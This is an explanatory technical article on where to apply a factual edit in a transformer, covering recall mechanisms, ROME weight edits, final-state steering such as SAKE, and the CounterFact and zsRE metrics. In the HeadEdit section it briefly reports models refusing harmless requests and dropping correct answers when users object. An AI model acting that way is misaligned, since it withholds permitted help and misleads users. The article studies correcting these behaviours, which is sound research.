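# Where to apply a factual edit in a transformer: the final state, the subject tokens or the MLP weights

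## How a transformer recalls a fact and how an edit is tested

Knowledge editing aims to change one fact in a language model's output without retraining the model or altering other facts. A language model picks up facts as it learns to predict the next piece of text in large amounts of writing. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", for example, GPT-2 XL continues with "Seattle". Some of these facts go out of date after training, as when a company moves, and others were wrong in the training text. Retraining a large model on corrected text is expensive, and plain fine-tuning on a single sentence tends to change much more than the intended fact.

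Most current language models are transformers, and an engineer can make such a change in several places in a transformer. The engineer can alter the last vector that the model computes before it scores the possible next words, add a vector where the model processes the name "Space Needle", or rewrite one of the model's weight matrices. All three can change "Seattle" to "Paris" on the prompt above, but they behave differently on other prompts because of how a transformer gets from a name to an answer.

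*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) represents a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, $(s, r, o)$. In the running example, $s$ is the Space Needle, $r$ is "is in the city of", the old object $o^c$ is Seattle and the new object $o^*$ is Paris. The new fact is deliberately false, because a true correction may already appear in the training text and the model may lean towards it before the edit. Hardly any text puts the Space Needle in Paris, so if the model puts it there after an edit, the edit caused the change.

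### From tokens to word scores

A transformer first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and splits "Space Needle" into "Space", "Need" and "le". In GPT-style models, each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions, so the whole name first becomes available at "le", the last subject token.

Each token $i$ starts as a vector $h_i^{(0)}$, which then passes through a stack of layers: 48 in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and 28 in GPT-J (6 billion), the two models behind most of the early results on editing. Layer $l$ updates the vector by addition:

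$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $a_i^{(l)}$ is the output of the layer's attention and $m_i^{(l)}$ is the output of its MLP, a small two-step neural network. The running sum at each position is called the residual stream. Each layer adds to this sum without overwriting it, so an edit in the middle of the network can reach the output unless a later layer adds something that cancels it.

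Attention computes $a_i^{(l)}$ from the vectors $h_1^{(l-1)}, \dots, h_i^{(l-1)}$ at the current position and all earlier ones. It has many parallel heads, each with its own weighting of the earlier positions. Attention is the only component that moves information from one token to another, so the model can predict "Seattle" at the prompt's last word, "of", only if attention brings information there from "Space Needle".

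The MLP works on one position at a time. Let $x$ be the residual stream at that position once the layer's attention has added its output. Without the indices for layer and token, the MLP then takes two steps:

$$k = \sigma\left(W_{fc}\,\gamma(x)\right)$$

$$m = W_{proj}\,k$$

The function $\gamma$ normalises the input. The matrix $W_{fc}$ expands it into a longer vector, the nonlinearity $\sigma$ suppresses many of the entries, and $W_{proj}$ maps the result back to the width of the residual stream. (GPT-J runs attention and MLP side by side, so its MLP receives $h_i^{(l-1)}$ alone. Llama-type models have an additional gating matrix. In both, a last matrix still maps the long vector back.)

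In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), Geva, Schuster and colleagues proposed viewing these two matrices as a memory. Each hidden unit of the MLP has a key vector that captures some pattern in the input, and a value vector that represents the tokens likely to follow that pattern. Meng and colleagues instead define keys and values for the whole layer. Their key is the complete long vector $k = \sigma(W_{fc}\,\gamma(\cdot))$, and their value is the second matrix's output, $v = W_{proj}\,k$. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) compare the two readings in *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, a tool for inspecting edits layer by layer. They point out that the first reading gives a finite list of keys, one per hidden unit, while the second allows infinitely many. The weight edit in this comparison uses the layer-wide reading. These keys and values are unrelated to the ones in attention.

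After the last layer $L$, the model uses only the vector at the last token $T$. This is the final state, $h_T^{(L)}$. The unembedding matrix $U$ has one row $u_w$ for every vocabulary token $w$, and it turns the final state into one score, or logit, per token. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(w) = \frac{\exp\left(u_w \cdot h_T^{(L)}\right)}{\sum_{w'} \exp\left(u_{w'} \cdot h_T^{(L)}\right)}$$

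(The formula leaves out a last normalisation of $h_T^{(L)}$ and any bias terms.) When one compares just two candidates the denominator drops out:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{Paris})}{P(\text{Seattle})} = \left(u_{\text{Paris}} - u_{\text{Seattle}}\right) \cdot h_T^{(L)}$$

The model prefers Paris exactly when this product is positive. Every edit has to change its sign, wherever in the network the edit begins.

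One can also multiply $U$ by a residual-stream vector from any layer and position and list the highest-scoring tokens, a technique called the logit lens. These tokens only approximate what the vector encodes, and the approximation is poor in early layers, because the model itself applies $U$ only at the end.

### The path from "Space Needle" to "Seattle"

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, used this technique to follow about 1,200 factual prompts through GPT-2 XL and about as many through GPT-J, using only prompts that that model completed correctly. They describe recall in three stages.

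Recall begins with enrichment, in which the vector at the last subject token comes to encode many attributes of the subject as it moves through the early and middle layers. For "Iron Man" in GPT-2 XL, the top tokens at layer 40 include Marvel, Ultron, Avenger and Stark. Geva and colleagues took the 50 highest-scoring tokens at the last subject position and counted how many occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share approached 50% in the upper-middle layers. For the averaged input embeddings of the subject's tokens, it was only 4.1% in GPT-2 XL and 11.5% in GPT-J, so most of this information comes from the layers rather than the words themselves. The MLPs are the main source. Setting the output of ten consecutive early MLPs to zero cut the share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention cut it by less than 30%. By the end of this stage, the vector at "le" should point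 towards Seattle, but also towards towers, tourism and the World's Fair.

Meanwhile, the relation reaches the last position. Geva and colleagues blocked the last token from attending to the words outside the subject, over a window of nine layers in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, and the probability of the right answer fell by 35 to 45%. Blocking attention to the subject tokens reduced it by up to 60%, with the largest effect in higher layers. The last position therefore receives information from "is in the city of" before it receives decisive information from "Space Needle".

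In the last stage, extraction, attention at the last position picks the requested attribute out of the enriched subject vector. In GPT-2 XL, the model's eventual answer was the top token in the last position's attention output, in at least one layer, for 68.2% of the prompts, compared with 31.3% for MLP outputs. Extraction is more than copying, since at that moment the answer ranked around 1,000th on average in the subject vector but first in what attention added. Later layers refine the sum, and the unembedding turns it into "Seattle".

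Meng and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion using causal tracing, which corrupts the subject's input and then restores single internal states to see which ones recover the answer. They put more emphasis on the middle MLPs and treat attention in the upper layers as passing along what those MLPs recalled. Geva and colleagues found that attention heads also store facts. In 30.2% of extraction events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, some attention head had the mapping from subject to answer in its parameters, which an edit to one MLP matrix does not change.

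The evidence for this account so far comes from two GPT models, and even in GPT-2 XL the method detected no extraction by attention in roughly three prompts in ten. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) repeated the tests on 17 models with 100 known facts each. GPT and LLaMA models fitted the account, with early MLPs dominant at the last subject token. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, and in a DeepSeek model distilled into Qwen, early attention layers contributed more than the MLPs. However, cutting out those attention layers by one procedure had little effect, and only a more direct knockout agreed with the first result. The DeepSeek model has Qwen's architecture, so the exception concerns one family. Even so, the MLP may not be the right place to edit Qwen, even if it works for GPT-2 XL.

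The broader claim that different token positions matter at different layers has held up better. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, swapped residual-stream vectors in edited copies of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct and found that the last subject token affected the answer mainly in the earlier layers and the last position in the later ones. Recent work has also found parallel routes to the answer. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, summarise the current view as several mechanisms, spread over the subject, the relation and the last token, whose contributions add up.

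In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) study facts that depend on a year, such as which club Cristiano Ronaldo played for in 2010 or 2020. In four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the year influenced the answer by two routes. It changed the vector at the last subject token to favour that year's club, and the last position also attended directly to the year. Both routes operated in most prompts. If ordinary facts resemble dated ones in this respect, an edit at the subject tokens controls much of the information that reaches the answer, but not all of it.

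### Where an edit enters and what sets it off

The three kinds of edit act at different points on this path. A weight edit changes $W_{proj}$ in a middle layer, where enrichment takes place. The best-known method of this kind is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), by Meng and colleagues. A subject-token edit inserts a subject vector into the residual stream at the tokens of "Space Needle" while the model runs. A final-state edit changes the state after the last layer, when recall is over and only the unembedding remains.

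A full description of an edit specifies where it is applied, what it writes, what triggers it, which computation still follows it and how long it lasts. The trigger determines which inputs the edit affects. It can be a person who switches the edit on for chosen prompts, a string match for "Space Needle" in the text, a threshold on the distance between the current hidden vector and a stored one, or a match with a stored key inside the MLP.

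| Edit | What it writes | Usual trigger | Computation that still follows | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final state | A vector that moves the scores from Seattle to Paris | A person, a string match or a distance threshold | The unembedding | As long as the added code runs |
| Subject vector | A learned vector at the tokens of "Space Needle" | A person or a string match that locates the name | All later layers, at the subject and at every later position | As long as the added code runs |
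| MLP weights | A rank-one change to one matrix $W_{proj}$ | The match between the current key and the stored key | All later layers, at the subject and at every later position | Until someone restores the old weights |

The weight edit is unusual because the update itself determines which subjects trigger it. A rank-one update replaces $W_{proj}$ with $W_{proj} + c\,r^{\top}$, the product of a column vector $c$ and a row vector $r^{\top}$ added to the original weights. For any key $k$, the MLP then returns its old value plus $c\,(r^{\top}k)$. This addition is always along $c$, and its size depends on how well $k$ matches $r$. It is large for the key that "Space Needle" produces and, if the method has chosen $r$ well, close to zero for most others. The edit therefore needs no separate step to detect the subject, but a subject with a similar key will also be pushed somewhat towards Paris.

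A comparison between two edits should account for both where each edit is applied and what triggers it. Suppose an engineer adds a vector favouring Paris to the final state on every prompt. The model will then also tend to complete "Pike Place Market is in the city of" with "Paris", and the edit will look unspecific. If the engineer adds the same vector at the same place, but only when the text contains "Space Needle", the model will still place the market in Seattle. A subject vector added to the MLP output at "le" can equal $c\,(r^{\top}k)$ exactly, so that it has the same effect as the weight edit on the original prompt. The two can still differ on other prompts if a string match triggers the subject vector. The string match misses a misspelt "Space Needel", which may still produce a key close enough to trigger the weight edit. It also leaves prompts about Pike Place Market unchanged,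 while the weight edit may affect them.

What else a model can do with a new fact depends on how much computation follows the edit. After an edit to the final state, only one matrix product is left. Attention in each layer takes its input from the layer below, so no later position can attend to the final state, and the edit can affect the rest of the text only through the word the model prints as a result. A change at "le" in "Space Needle" in a middle layer of GPT-2 XL is followed by about thirty more layers, and every later token can attend to it. This may let the model combine "Space Needle" and "Paris" with a question about currency or language, but it also gives the change more opportunity to have unintended effects.

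The later layers also may not handle an inserted fact as they handle a learned one. Benz and colleagues show this for the birthplace of Elon Musk in GPT-2 XL. In the unedited model, a token related to South Africa ("Cape") first entered the ten highest-scoring tokens at layer 39, and "South" ranked first at layer 42. After a ROME edit at layer 17 changed the birthplace to Germany, "Germany" ranked first from layer 24. This is a single example, but it gives some reason to doubt that a weight edit simply swaps one stored object for another.

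### Efficacy, generalisation and specificity

To compare edits one needs prompts on which the answer ought to change and prompts on which it ought to stay. For the running example they could look like this:

| Kind of prompt | Example | Answer wanted after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The Space Needle is in the city of | Paris |
| Reworded | To go up the Space Needle, tourists first travel to | Paris |
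| Neighbourhood | Pike Place Market is in the city of | Seattle |
| Another relation of the same subject | The Space Needle opened to visitors in the year | 1962 |
| Reversed | The best-known observation tower in Seattle is the | Anything but "Space Needle" |
| Implied fact | The Space Needle stands in the country of | France |

CounterFact, the benchmark Meng and colleagues introduced with ROME, contains 21,919 false facts. For each one, it scores the model on the original prompt used for the edit, two rewordings and ten neighbourhood prompts. It also includes prompts for longer passages, which test whether the model still writes fluently and consistently with the new fact. One of the false facts places the headquarters of Gazi University in Glasgow instead of Ankara. The rewordings, "The headquarter of Gazi University is located in" and "Gazi University is headquartered in", are very close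 to the original, "The headquarters of Gazi University is in". The neighbourhood prompts ask for the headquarters of other organisations in Ankara.

All three main scores compare the probabilities of two objects and count how often the comparison comes out as it should. Efficacy is the share of edits after which

$$P(o^*) > P(o^c)$$

on the original prompt. Generalisation, which CounterFact reports as the paraphrase score, is the share of reworded prompts that satisfy the same inequality. For specificity, the neighbourhood score, the inequality turns round: on a prompt about a neighbouring subject $s_n$, for which $o^c$ is the correct answer, the edited model should still give

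$$P(o^c) > P(o^*)$$

The combined score is the harmonic mean of efficacy, generalisation and specificity, so one low value reduces it sharply. One editor that Meng and colleagues tested was a network trained on CounterFact itself to predict weight changes. On GPT-2 XL, it reached 99.9% efficacy and 95.8% generalisation but only 6.9% specificity. An ordinary average would give it 67.5, but its harmonic mean is 18.1, below the unedited model's 30.5.

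The baseline for each score is the unedited model's score. Before editing, GPT-2 XL prefers the false object on 22.2% of the original prompts and 24.7% of the reworded ones. It prefers the true object on 78.1% of neighbourhood prompts, so an edit that doesn't affect these prompts scores about 78 on them. The corresponding baseline for GPT-J is 83.0.

These scores only compare the probabilities of two words, so an edit can count as a success even if the model would print neither. If an edited model gives "Paris" 2%, "Seattle" 1% and "the" 40%, the edit succeeds. Similarly, if the edited model places Pike Place Market in "London", the neighbourhood score doesn't fall as long as Seattle stays more probable than Paris. CounterFact therefore also reports the average gap between the two probabilities. For example, MEND, another editor that predicts weight changes with a trained network, made GPT-2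 XL prefer the new object on 65.4% of reworded prompts, but with an average lead of only 12.2 percentage points.

The meaning of "locality" varies between papers. Xie and colleagues use it for what CounterFact scores as specificity, whereas Benz and colleagues use it to mean that an edit changes only a small part of the parameters.

The CounterFact scores do not cover the last three rows of the table of prompts. The opening year and the country are both facts about the edited subject, but the year should stay the same, while the country should change because it follows from the city. An edit that ties the name "Space Needle" to "Paris" regardless of the question would do well on rewordings and fail on the year. One that affects only questions about cities would keep the year but leave the tower in the United States. The reversed prompt is harder still. Meng and colleagues state that ROME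 edits work in one direction, so changing what follows "Space Needle" leaves what follows "Seattle" as it was, and the other direction needs a second edit. Even the right answer to the reversed prompt is awkward in this example, because a tower in Paris would have to compete with the Eiffel Tower.

### Why unrelated questions show little damage

Each record in an older test, zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction), holds a question with a true answer to insert, a rewording of that question and an unrelated question drawn at random from elsewhere in the dataset. In one record, the edit inserts the year the army commissioned the Panzer 58, a tank, and the unrelated question is when the Wave Hill walk-off, an Australian strike, ended. For efficacy and generalisation, the right answer must be the model's top prediction, which is a stricter requirement than CounterFact's. Unlike CounterFact, zsRE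 measures specificity by accuracy on the unrelated question, which is a very weak test.

Meng and colleagues' results show this weakness, because all seven of the editing methods and variants look harmless if judged only on zsRE. GPT-2 XL answered 24.2% of the unrelated questions correctly before any edit and between 23.2 and 24.9% after the edits. Plain fine-tuning of one layer gave the lowest of these scores, one point below the unedited model, but the same kind of fine-tuning reduced the score on CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts from 78.1 to 40.4%. KE, a trained editor, scored slightly above the unedited model on zsRE but fell to 30.9% on CounterFact.

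Part of the explanation is that a model with 24% accuracy on the control questions already gets most of them wrong, and an edit can't lower its score on those. The larger part is that an edit changes the model's response to certain internal vectors, so it also affects inputs with similar vectors. These inputs probably include other Seattle landmarks but not an Australian strike, and a question drawn at random from thousands will rarely be among them. Meng and colleagues chose neighbours that shared the edited subject's old object because they expected such subjects to have internal vectors close to the edited subject's.

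Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) have since measured the connection in *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*. They took pairs of facts, one to be edited and one not, and computed the cosine similarity of the two facts' vectors at the last subject token in a middle layer before any edit. They then compared this similarity with how far the edit shifted the model's output on the unedited fact. Across GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 3 (8B), and five weight-editing methods, the rank correlation ranged from 0.70 to 0.92. They chose the 1,000 pairs for each model to cover both small and large shifts, which probably makes the correlation look stronger than it would in a random sample. Still, the correlation is consistently positive, which fits the contrast between zsRE and CounterFact.

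It also exposes a limit of neighbourhood prompts. Subjects can be close inside the model without being close in meaning, and Baser and colleagues describe edits to a fact in one field that disturb a fact in another with no apparent link. CounterFact tests for damage among subjects that share the old object, so it can miss damage to a fact about music whose representation happens to be close to the Space Needle's in a middle layer.

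## Editing the final state before unembedding

The final state is the easiest of the three places to analyse, because only the multiplication by the unembedding matrix $U$ comes after it. Take $h$ to be the final state once the model has normalised it, so that the logits are simply $Uh$. An engineer who adds a vector $d$ to this state gets

$$U(h+d) = Uh + Ud$$

The term $Uh$ is the list of logits the model would have produced without the edit. The term $Ud$ adds a number to each vocabulary token's logit, and that number is the same for every prompt because $Ud$ does not depend on $h$. If $d$ adds 2.5 to the logit of "Paris" after "The Space Needle is in the city of", it also adds 2.5 after "Water boils at a temperature of". Adding a fixed vector to the final state is therefore equivalent to adding a constant bias to each token's logit, so the edit is not specific to prompts about the Space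 Needle.

But the engineer can't choose these constants freely. The final state of GPT-2 XL has 1,600 entries, far fewer than the number of tokens in the vocabulary, so a vector that raises one token's logit also changes the logits of tokens with similar rows in $U$. A vector that favours "Paris" over "Seattle" probably raises "France" a little too.

### A worked example

Suppose that "Seattle" leads "Paris" by 3 logits on the original prompt, which makes it about 20 times as probable, and that the engineer wants "Paris" to lead by 2. Write $g = u_{\text{Paris}} - u_{\text{Seattle}}$ for the difference between the two rows of the unembedding. Before the edit $g \cdot h = -3$, and afterwards it should be 2, so the vector has to satisfy $g \cdot d = 5$. Many vectors do. The shortest one points along $g$, since any component at right angles to $g$ would add length without affecting the comparison:

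$$d = \frac{5}{\lVert g \rVert^2}\, g$$

If the squared distance between the two rows is $\lVert g \rVert^2 = 4$, this gives $d = 1.25\,g$. On every prompt, it moves the comparison between the two cities by 5 logits towards Paris. With some invented leads for other prompts, the result looks like this:

| Prompt | Seattle's lead before | After the edit | Answer wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Space Needle is in the city of | 3 | Paris leads by 2 | Paris |
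| To go up the Space Needle, tourists first travel to | 3.5 | Paris leads by 1.5 | Paris |
| Pike Place Market is in the city of | 4 | Paris leads by 1 | Seattle |
| The Museum of Pop Culture is in the city of | 6 | Seattle leads by 1 | Seattle |

The edit correctly changes the answer for the rewording, but it also wrongly changes the answer for the market. The museum's answer stays Seattle only because Seattle already had a large lead. A rewording of the Space Needle prompt with a lead of 6 would also keep Seattle as its answer, which would be a failure.

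Changing the strength of the edit doesn't solve this. A shift of 3.75 would flip both Space Needle prompts and neither of the others, but only because every rewording in the table has a smaller lead than every neighbour. If the table also had a rewording with a lead of 4.5, no single shift would flip every rewording without flipping a neighbour.

The same shift in logits can also have very different effects on probabilities. Counting only the two cities, a shift of 5 raises "Paris" from 5% to 88% if "Seattle" led by 3, but only from 0.005% to 0.7% if it led by 10. The bias therefore shows mostly where the favoured word was already plausible. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) saw this pattern in vectors they trained by reinforcement learning to improve a model's answers to maths problems. These vectors were unrelated to facts, but the algebra is the same.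 They added the last-layer vector in Qwen2.5-Math-7B at every position, but it mainly raised the probability of "To" as the first word of the answer. Appending "To" to the untrained model's prompt gave about three quarters of the same gain in accuracy. Vectors at the other layers shifted the final state in directions similar to one another (cosine similarity of at least 0.75) but unlike the last-layer vector (around 0.21).

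A bias can also change every logit without changing the text. In *HeadEdit*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added a fixed vector after the last layer of Qwen3-4B, only at the last position of the prompt. The logits changed on every prompt they tested, but the generated text stayed the same, as it did for the museum in the table.

With a trigger, the edited state becomes $h + t(x)\,d$, where $t(x)$ is 1 if the trigger fires on prompt $x$ and 0 otherwise. The engineer can now raise the shift from 5 to 10. Without a trigger, a shift of 10 would flip all four prompts in the table, but with one, the market and museum prompts keep their answers as long as the trigger doesn't fire on them. If the vector is strong enough, the trigger determines both generalisation (whether the new fact reaches a rewording) and specificity (whether a neighbour keeps its answer).

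### What the final normalisation changes

The algebra above is exact only for an edit after the model's final normalisation. An engineer who instead edits the residual stream as it leaves the last layer has one more operation to consider. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which turns a vector $x$ into

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of $x$, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. As Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, point out, one can fold the subtraction of the mean and both learned vectors into the neighbouring matrices. The division by $\sigma$ remains, because $\sigma$ is different for every $x$.

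Let $\tilde g$ be the difference between the Paris and Seattle rows after this folding, and ignore the constant that comes from $\beta$. If the engineer adds $d$ before the normalisation, Paris's lead becomes

$$\frac{\tilde g \cdot (x+d)}{\sigma(x+d)}$$

The denominator is positive, so it can't change which city wins. It does change how large a lead the vector can overcome. If Seattle led by $L$ logits before the edit, then $\tilde g \cdot x = -L\,\sigma(x)$, and the answer flips when

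$$L < \frac{\tilde g \cdot d}{\sigma(x)}$$

A vector that overcomes any lead below 5 on a prompt with $\sigma(x) = 1$ overcomes only leads below 4 on a prompt with $\sigma(x) = 1.25$. The shift now varies between prompts, but it varies with the size of the state and not with the subject, so it can't replace a trigger that limits the edit to the intended subject.

The division by $\sigma$ also lets a vector affect words that it doesn't directly favour or oppose. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* that about a dozen of the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small's final state have almost no direct effect on the logits. Some neurons in the last MLP write almost entirely into these dimensions. This increases $\sigma$, which shrinks all the logits together and makes the model less certain. An added vector with a component in these dimensions would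 do the same on every prompt where it is applied.

Baroni and colleagues measured how much changes in $\sigma$ matter for single attention heads in GPT-2 Small. They compared each head's true direct effect on the logit of the correct next token with an estimate that kept $\sigma$ fixed. The average error was about half the size of the average effect. Treating an edit before the normalisation as a fixed bias on the logits is therefore useful but only approximate.

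### SAKE: a fitted map and a distance threshold

SAKE (Steering Activations for Knowledge Editing) edits facts at the final state more flexibly than a fixed vector can. Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues (2025) argue that most editors work from a single prompt and therefore fit it too closely. Their method treats a fact as a set of prompts and learns how the final state should change across the set.

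The first step is to collect prompts. A language model such as GPT-4 writes 100 paraphrases of "The Space Needle is in the city of", each worded so that the city comes next. The set can also include implications of the new fact, such as "The Space Needle stands in the country of". Scialanga and colleagues used only paraphrases for CounterFact. For Popular, a set of 885 edits about well-known subjects that comes with tests of implied facts, they added 10 implications per edit for GPT-2 XL and around 50 for Llama 2 (7B).

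SAKE then runs the unedited model on these prompts and saves the final state at the last token. These are the source states, from which the model would go on to write "Seattle". To get the target states, it puts an instruction in front of each prompt, telling the model not to mention Seattle and to repeat a sentence that places the Space Needle in Paris. The prompt itself then follows, and the unedited model is about to write "Paris" because it has just read it. (The source set also contains versions with an instruction to repeat the old fact.)

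The third step is to fit a map from the source states to the target states. Let $\mu_s$ and $\Sigma_s$ be the mean and covariance matrix of the source states, and $\mu_t$ and $\Sigma_t$ those of the target states. The map is

$$m(h) = Ah + b$$

Let $R$ be the square root of $\Sigma_s$, the symmetric matrix that gives $\Sigma_s$ when multiplied by itself. Then

$$A = R^{-1}\left(R\,\Sigma_t R\right)^{1/2} R^{-1}, \qquad b = \mu_t - A\mu_s$$

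This formula comes from optimal transport, the theory of how to turn one distribution into another while moving everything as little as possible. If both sets of states follow normal distributions, $m$ is the map that does this. It sends the source mean to the target mean, since $A\mu_s + b = \mu_t$, and stretches or shrinks the source states so that their covariance matches the target's. If the two covariances are equal, $A$ is the identity matrix and $m$ just adds the fixed vector $\mu_t - \mu_s$. A few hundred states are too few to estimate a covariance matrix with 1,600 rows, so the software adds a small regularising constant.

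SAKE first checks whether the edit applies to a new prompt. It computes an embedding of the prompt (a vector that summarises it) and measures the Euclidean distance to the centre of the embeddings of the edit's own prompts. If the distance is below a threshold $\epsilon$, SAKE replaces the final state $h$ at the last token with $m(h)$, and the unembedding turns the result into logits. Otherwise, the model runs as usual. Each fact has its own map $m$ and centre, so an engineer can withdraw an edit by deleting both, without changing the model's weights.

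### What the threshold, the map and the layer contribute

Scialanga and colleagues varied the threshold on the first 150 edits in CounterFact. As $\epsilon$ grew, generalisation rose and specificity fell, because a wider radius takes in more rewordings and more neighbours. A threshold can separate the two groups only if all the rewordings are closer to the centre than the neighbours. CounterFact makes this difficult because the neighbour "Pike Place Market is in the city of" shares most of its words with the original prompt, while the rewording "To go up the Space Needle, tourists first travel to" shares very few. For their main CounterFact runs they used 6.75 for both models, and for Popular they used 5.5 on GPT-2 XL and 5.3 on Llama 2.

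They also varied the number of training paraphrases on the same 150 edits, leaving SAKE's detector unchanged. More paraphrases improved efficacy and generalisation, and 50 were enough to reach 92% efficacy and 84% generalisation. Specificity did not fall as the number grew, which makes sense if it depends mainly on the detector. With the same detector, ActAdd, a rival method that adds a simple difference vector, had similar specificity (82.8% on GPT-2 XL, against 84.5% for SAKE).

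Scialanga and colleagues also tested whether SAKE needs the full map. They replaced $m(h)$ with $h + (\mu_t - \mu_s)$, which adds a fixed vector to $h$, and kept the same trigger. On 2,000 CounterFact edits, this reduced efficacy on GPT-2 XL from 97.0% to 85.1% and generalisation from 84.9% to 35.5%. On Llama 2, generalisation fell from 82.0% to 40.7%. They did not report specificity for the fixed vector, arguing that scope detection largely determines it.

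This drop qualifies the claim that the trigger decides generalisation. A rewording that the trigger misses keeps the old answer, but the edit also has to be strong enough to change the answer on each prompt that it reaches. The fixed vector gives all of these prompts the same shift, so the old answer survives where it has a large lead. Scialanga and colleagues added the difference of the means without rescaling it, and a longer vector might have recovered part of the loss.

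The SAKE experiments never apply the map at another layer. Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026) come closest to testing this in *The Anatomy of an Edit*. They keep SAKE's detector and still edit at the last token, but apply the map earlier in the network. Their method edits a range of layers at once, changing the attention output at each layer so that the residual stream right after attention matches the mapped state. The results below are for 120 CounterFact edits on GPT-2 XL, whose layers are numbered 0 to 47.

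| Where the map acts | Efficacy (%) | Generalisation (%) | Specificity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAKE, layer 47 | 99 | 85 | 83 |
| Residual stream, layer 20 only | 2.5 | 3.8 | 100 |
| Residual stream, layer 25 only | 16.7 | 8.3 | 99.2 |
| Residual stream, layer 30 only | 60.8 | 55.0 | 93.5 |
| After attention, layers 15 to 40 | 99.2 | 92.5 | 87.1 |
| After attention, layers 31 to 47 | 100 | 92.5 | 87.1 |

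(An edit that does nothing scores 100% on specificity here, so the score measures agreement with the unedited model, and CounterFact's baseline of 78 doesn't apply.)

When the map is applied at a single layer, it works worse the earlier that layer is. The account of recall from GPT-2 XL suggests why. At layer 20, the last token's vector doesn't yet contain most of the answer, and the vector at "le" still points towards Seattle, so attention in later layers can reintroduce "Seattle". An edit after the last layer doesn't have this problem.

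Editing the ranges of layers gave better generalisation than SAKE, including on LLaMA2-7B (91% against 83%). But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth, because the new method edits up to 26 layers instead of one, intervenes at a different point within each layer and fits its map in a compressed space of 512 dimensions. When Cao and colleagues mapped the plain residual stream, generalisation was 81.7% over layers 31 to 47, slightly below SAKE's, and 89.2% over layers 15 to 40. Editing many layers seems to help somewhat, but the results don't show that the last layer is a bad place for an edit at the last token.

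The specificity scores reflect the trigger more than the layer. All four ranges that started at layer 15 or later gave exactly 87.1% with the settings in the table. On LLaMA2-7B, specificity was 88.8% in all eight configurations, including one that edited only the MLP outputs and never produced the new answer on the original prompt. The simplest explanation is that the detector fires on the same neighbours each time, and the edit then spoils their answers wherever it is applied. SAKE's score of 83% may also partly reflect the detector's threshold. Cao and colleagues list a threshold of 6.5, and if their SAKE run kept the original 6.75, its wider radius would have included more neighbours.

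### The same edit as a change to the unembedding

Since SAKE's map is linear apart from the constant $b$, its effect on the logits has a second description:

$$U(Ah+b) = (UA)h + Ub$$

On prompts that trigger the edit, SAKE's change to the final state has the same effect as replacing the unembedding matrix $U$ with $UA$ and adding a fixed bias $Ub$ to the logits.

He and colleagues work out this equivalence for HeadEdit, which aims at behaviour and does not insert facts. They use it to reduce refusals of harmless requests, unnecessary calls to tools, and cases in which a model gives up a correct answer because the user objects. For each prompt in a training set, they take a desirable and an undesirable completion and compute the difference between the model's final states on the two. After subtracting the average difference, they use a singular value decomposition to find the few directions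 (at most eight) along which the differences vary most. These directions, as orthonormal columns, form a matrix $V$. HeadEdit then weakens, removes or reverses the part of the final state that lies along them:

$$h' = (I - \alpha VV^{\top})h$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength. With $\alpha = 1$ this part disappears, and with a larger value it changes sign. Multiplying by $U$ gives

$$Uh' = U(I - \alpha VV^{\top})h = U'h, \qquad U' = U - \alpha\,UVV^{\top}$$

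The change from $U$ to $U'$ has rank at most the number of columns in $V$. HeadEdit applies it only while the model generates the first word of its answer, and leaves the stored matrix unchanged.

The change in the logits is $-\alpha(UV)(V^{\top}h)$, which depends on $h$, so a projection is not a fixed bias on words. But an edit can depend on the state without being specific to the subject, as the Space Needle example shows. Let $V$ have a single column, the unit vector along $g$. To turn Seattle's lead of 3 into a lead of 2 for Paris, $\alpha$ has to be 5/3, and the edit then multiplies the difference between the two cities by $-2/3$ on every prompt. Paris now leads by 2.7 logits for Pike Place Market and by 4 for the museum. If the model correctly had "Paris" ahead of "Seattle" by 3 for the Eiffel Tower, the edit puts "Seattle" ahead. Without a trigger, this edit does more damage than the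 fixed vector.

HeadEdit's results show a milder version of the problem. On Qwen3-4B, it reduced tool calls from 97.8% to 52.9% of the cases where the model needed no tool, but also from 99.7% to 80.9% of the cases where the model did need one. That is a reasonable trade-off when changing a general habit, and He and colleagues report a net gain in accuracy, but a similar side effect from editing a single fact would mean poor specificity.

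In principle, an engineer could build the trigger into the matrix by finding a direction that only the final states of Space Needle prompts contain. This is difficult because the unedited model ranks "Seattle" first for both the Space Needle and the Pike Place Market prompts, so their final states must have much in common. Experiments would be needed to find out how much else those states retain about the two subjects. SAKE avoids this question by using an embedding of the prompt instead.

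### What the model can't do with the new fact

An advantage of editing the final state is that no later layer can undo the edit. Scialanga and colleagues tested this with prompts that dispute the new fact, for example by insisting on a different answer. On 150 CounterFact edits, GPT-2 XL with SAKE still gave the new answer 98.7% of the time. This rigidity could also be a drawback. If a user asks about a novel in which the Space Needle stands in Rome and the question is close enough to trigger the edit, the map will still push the model towards Paris.

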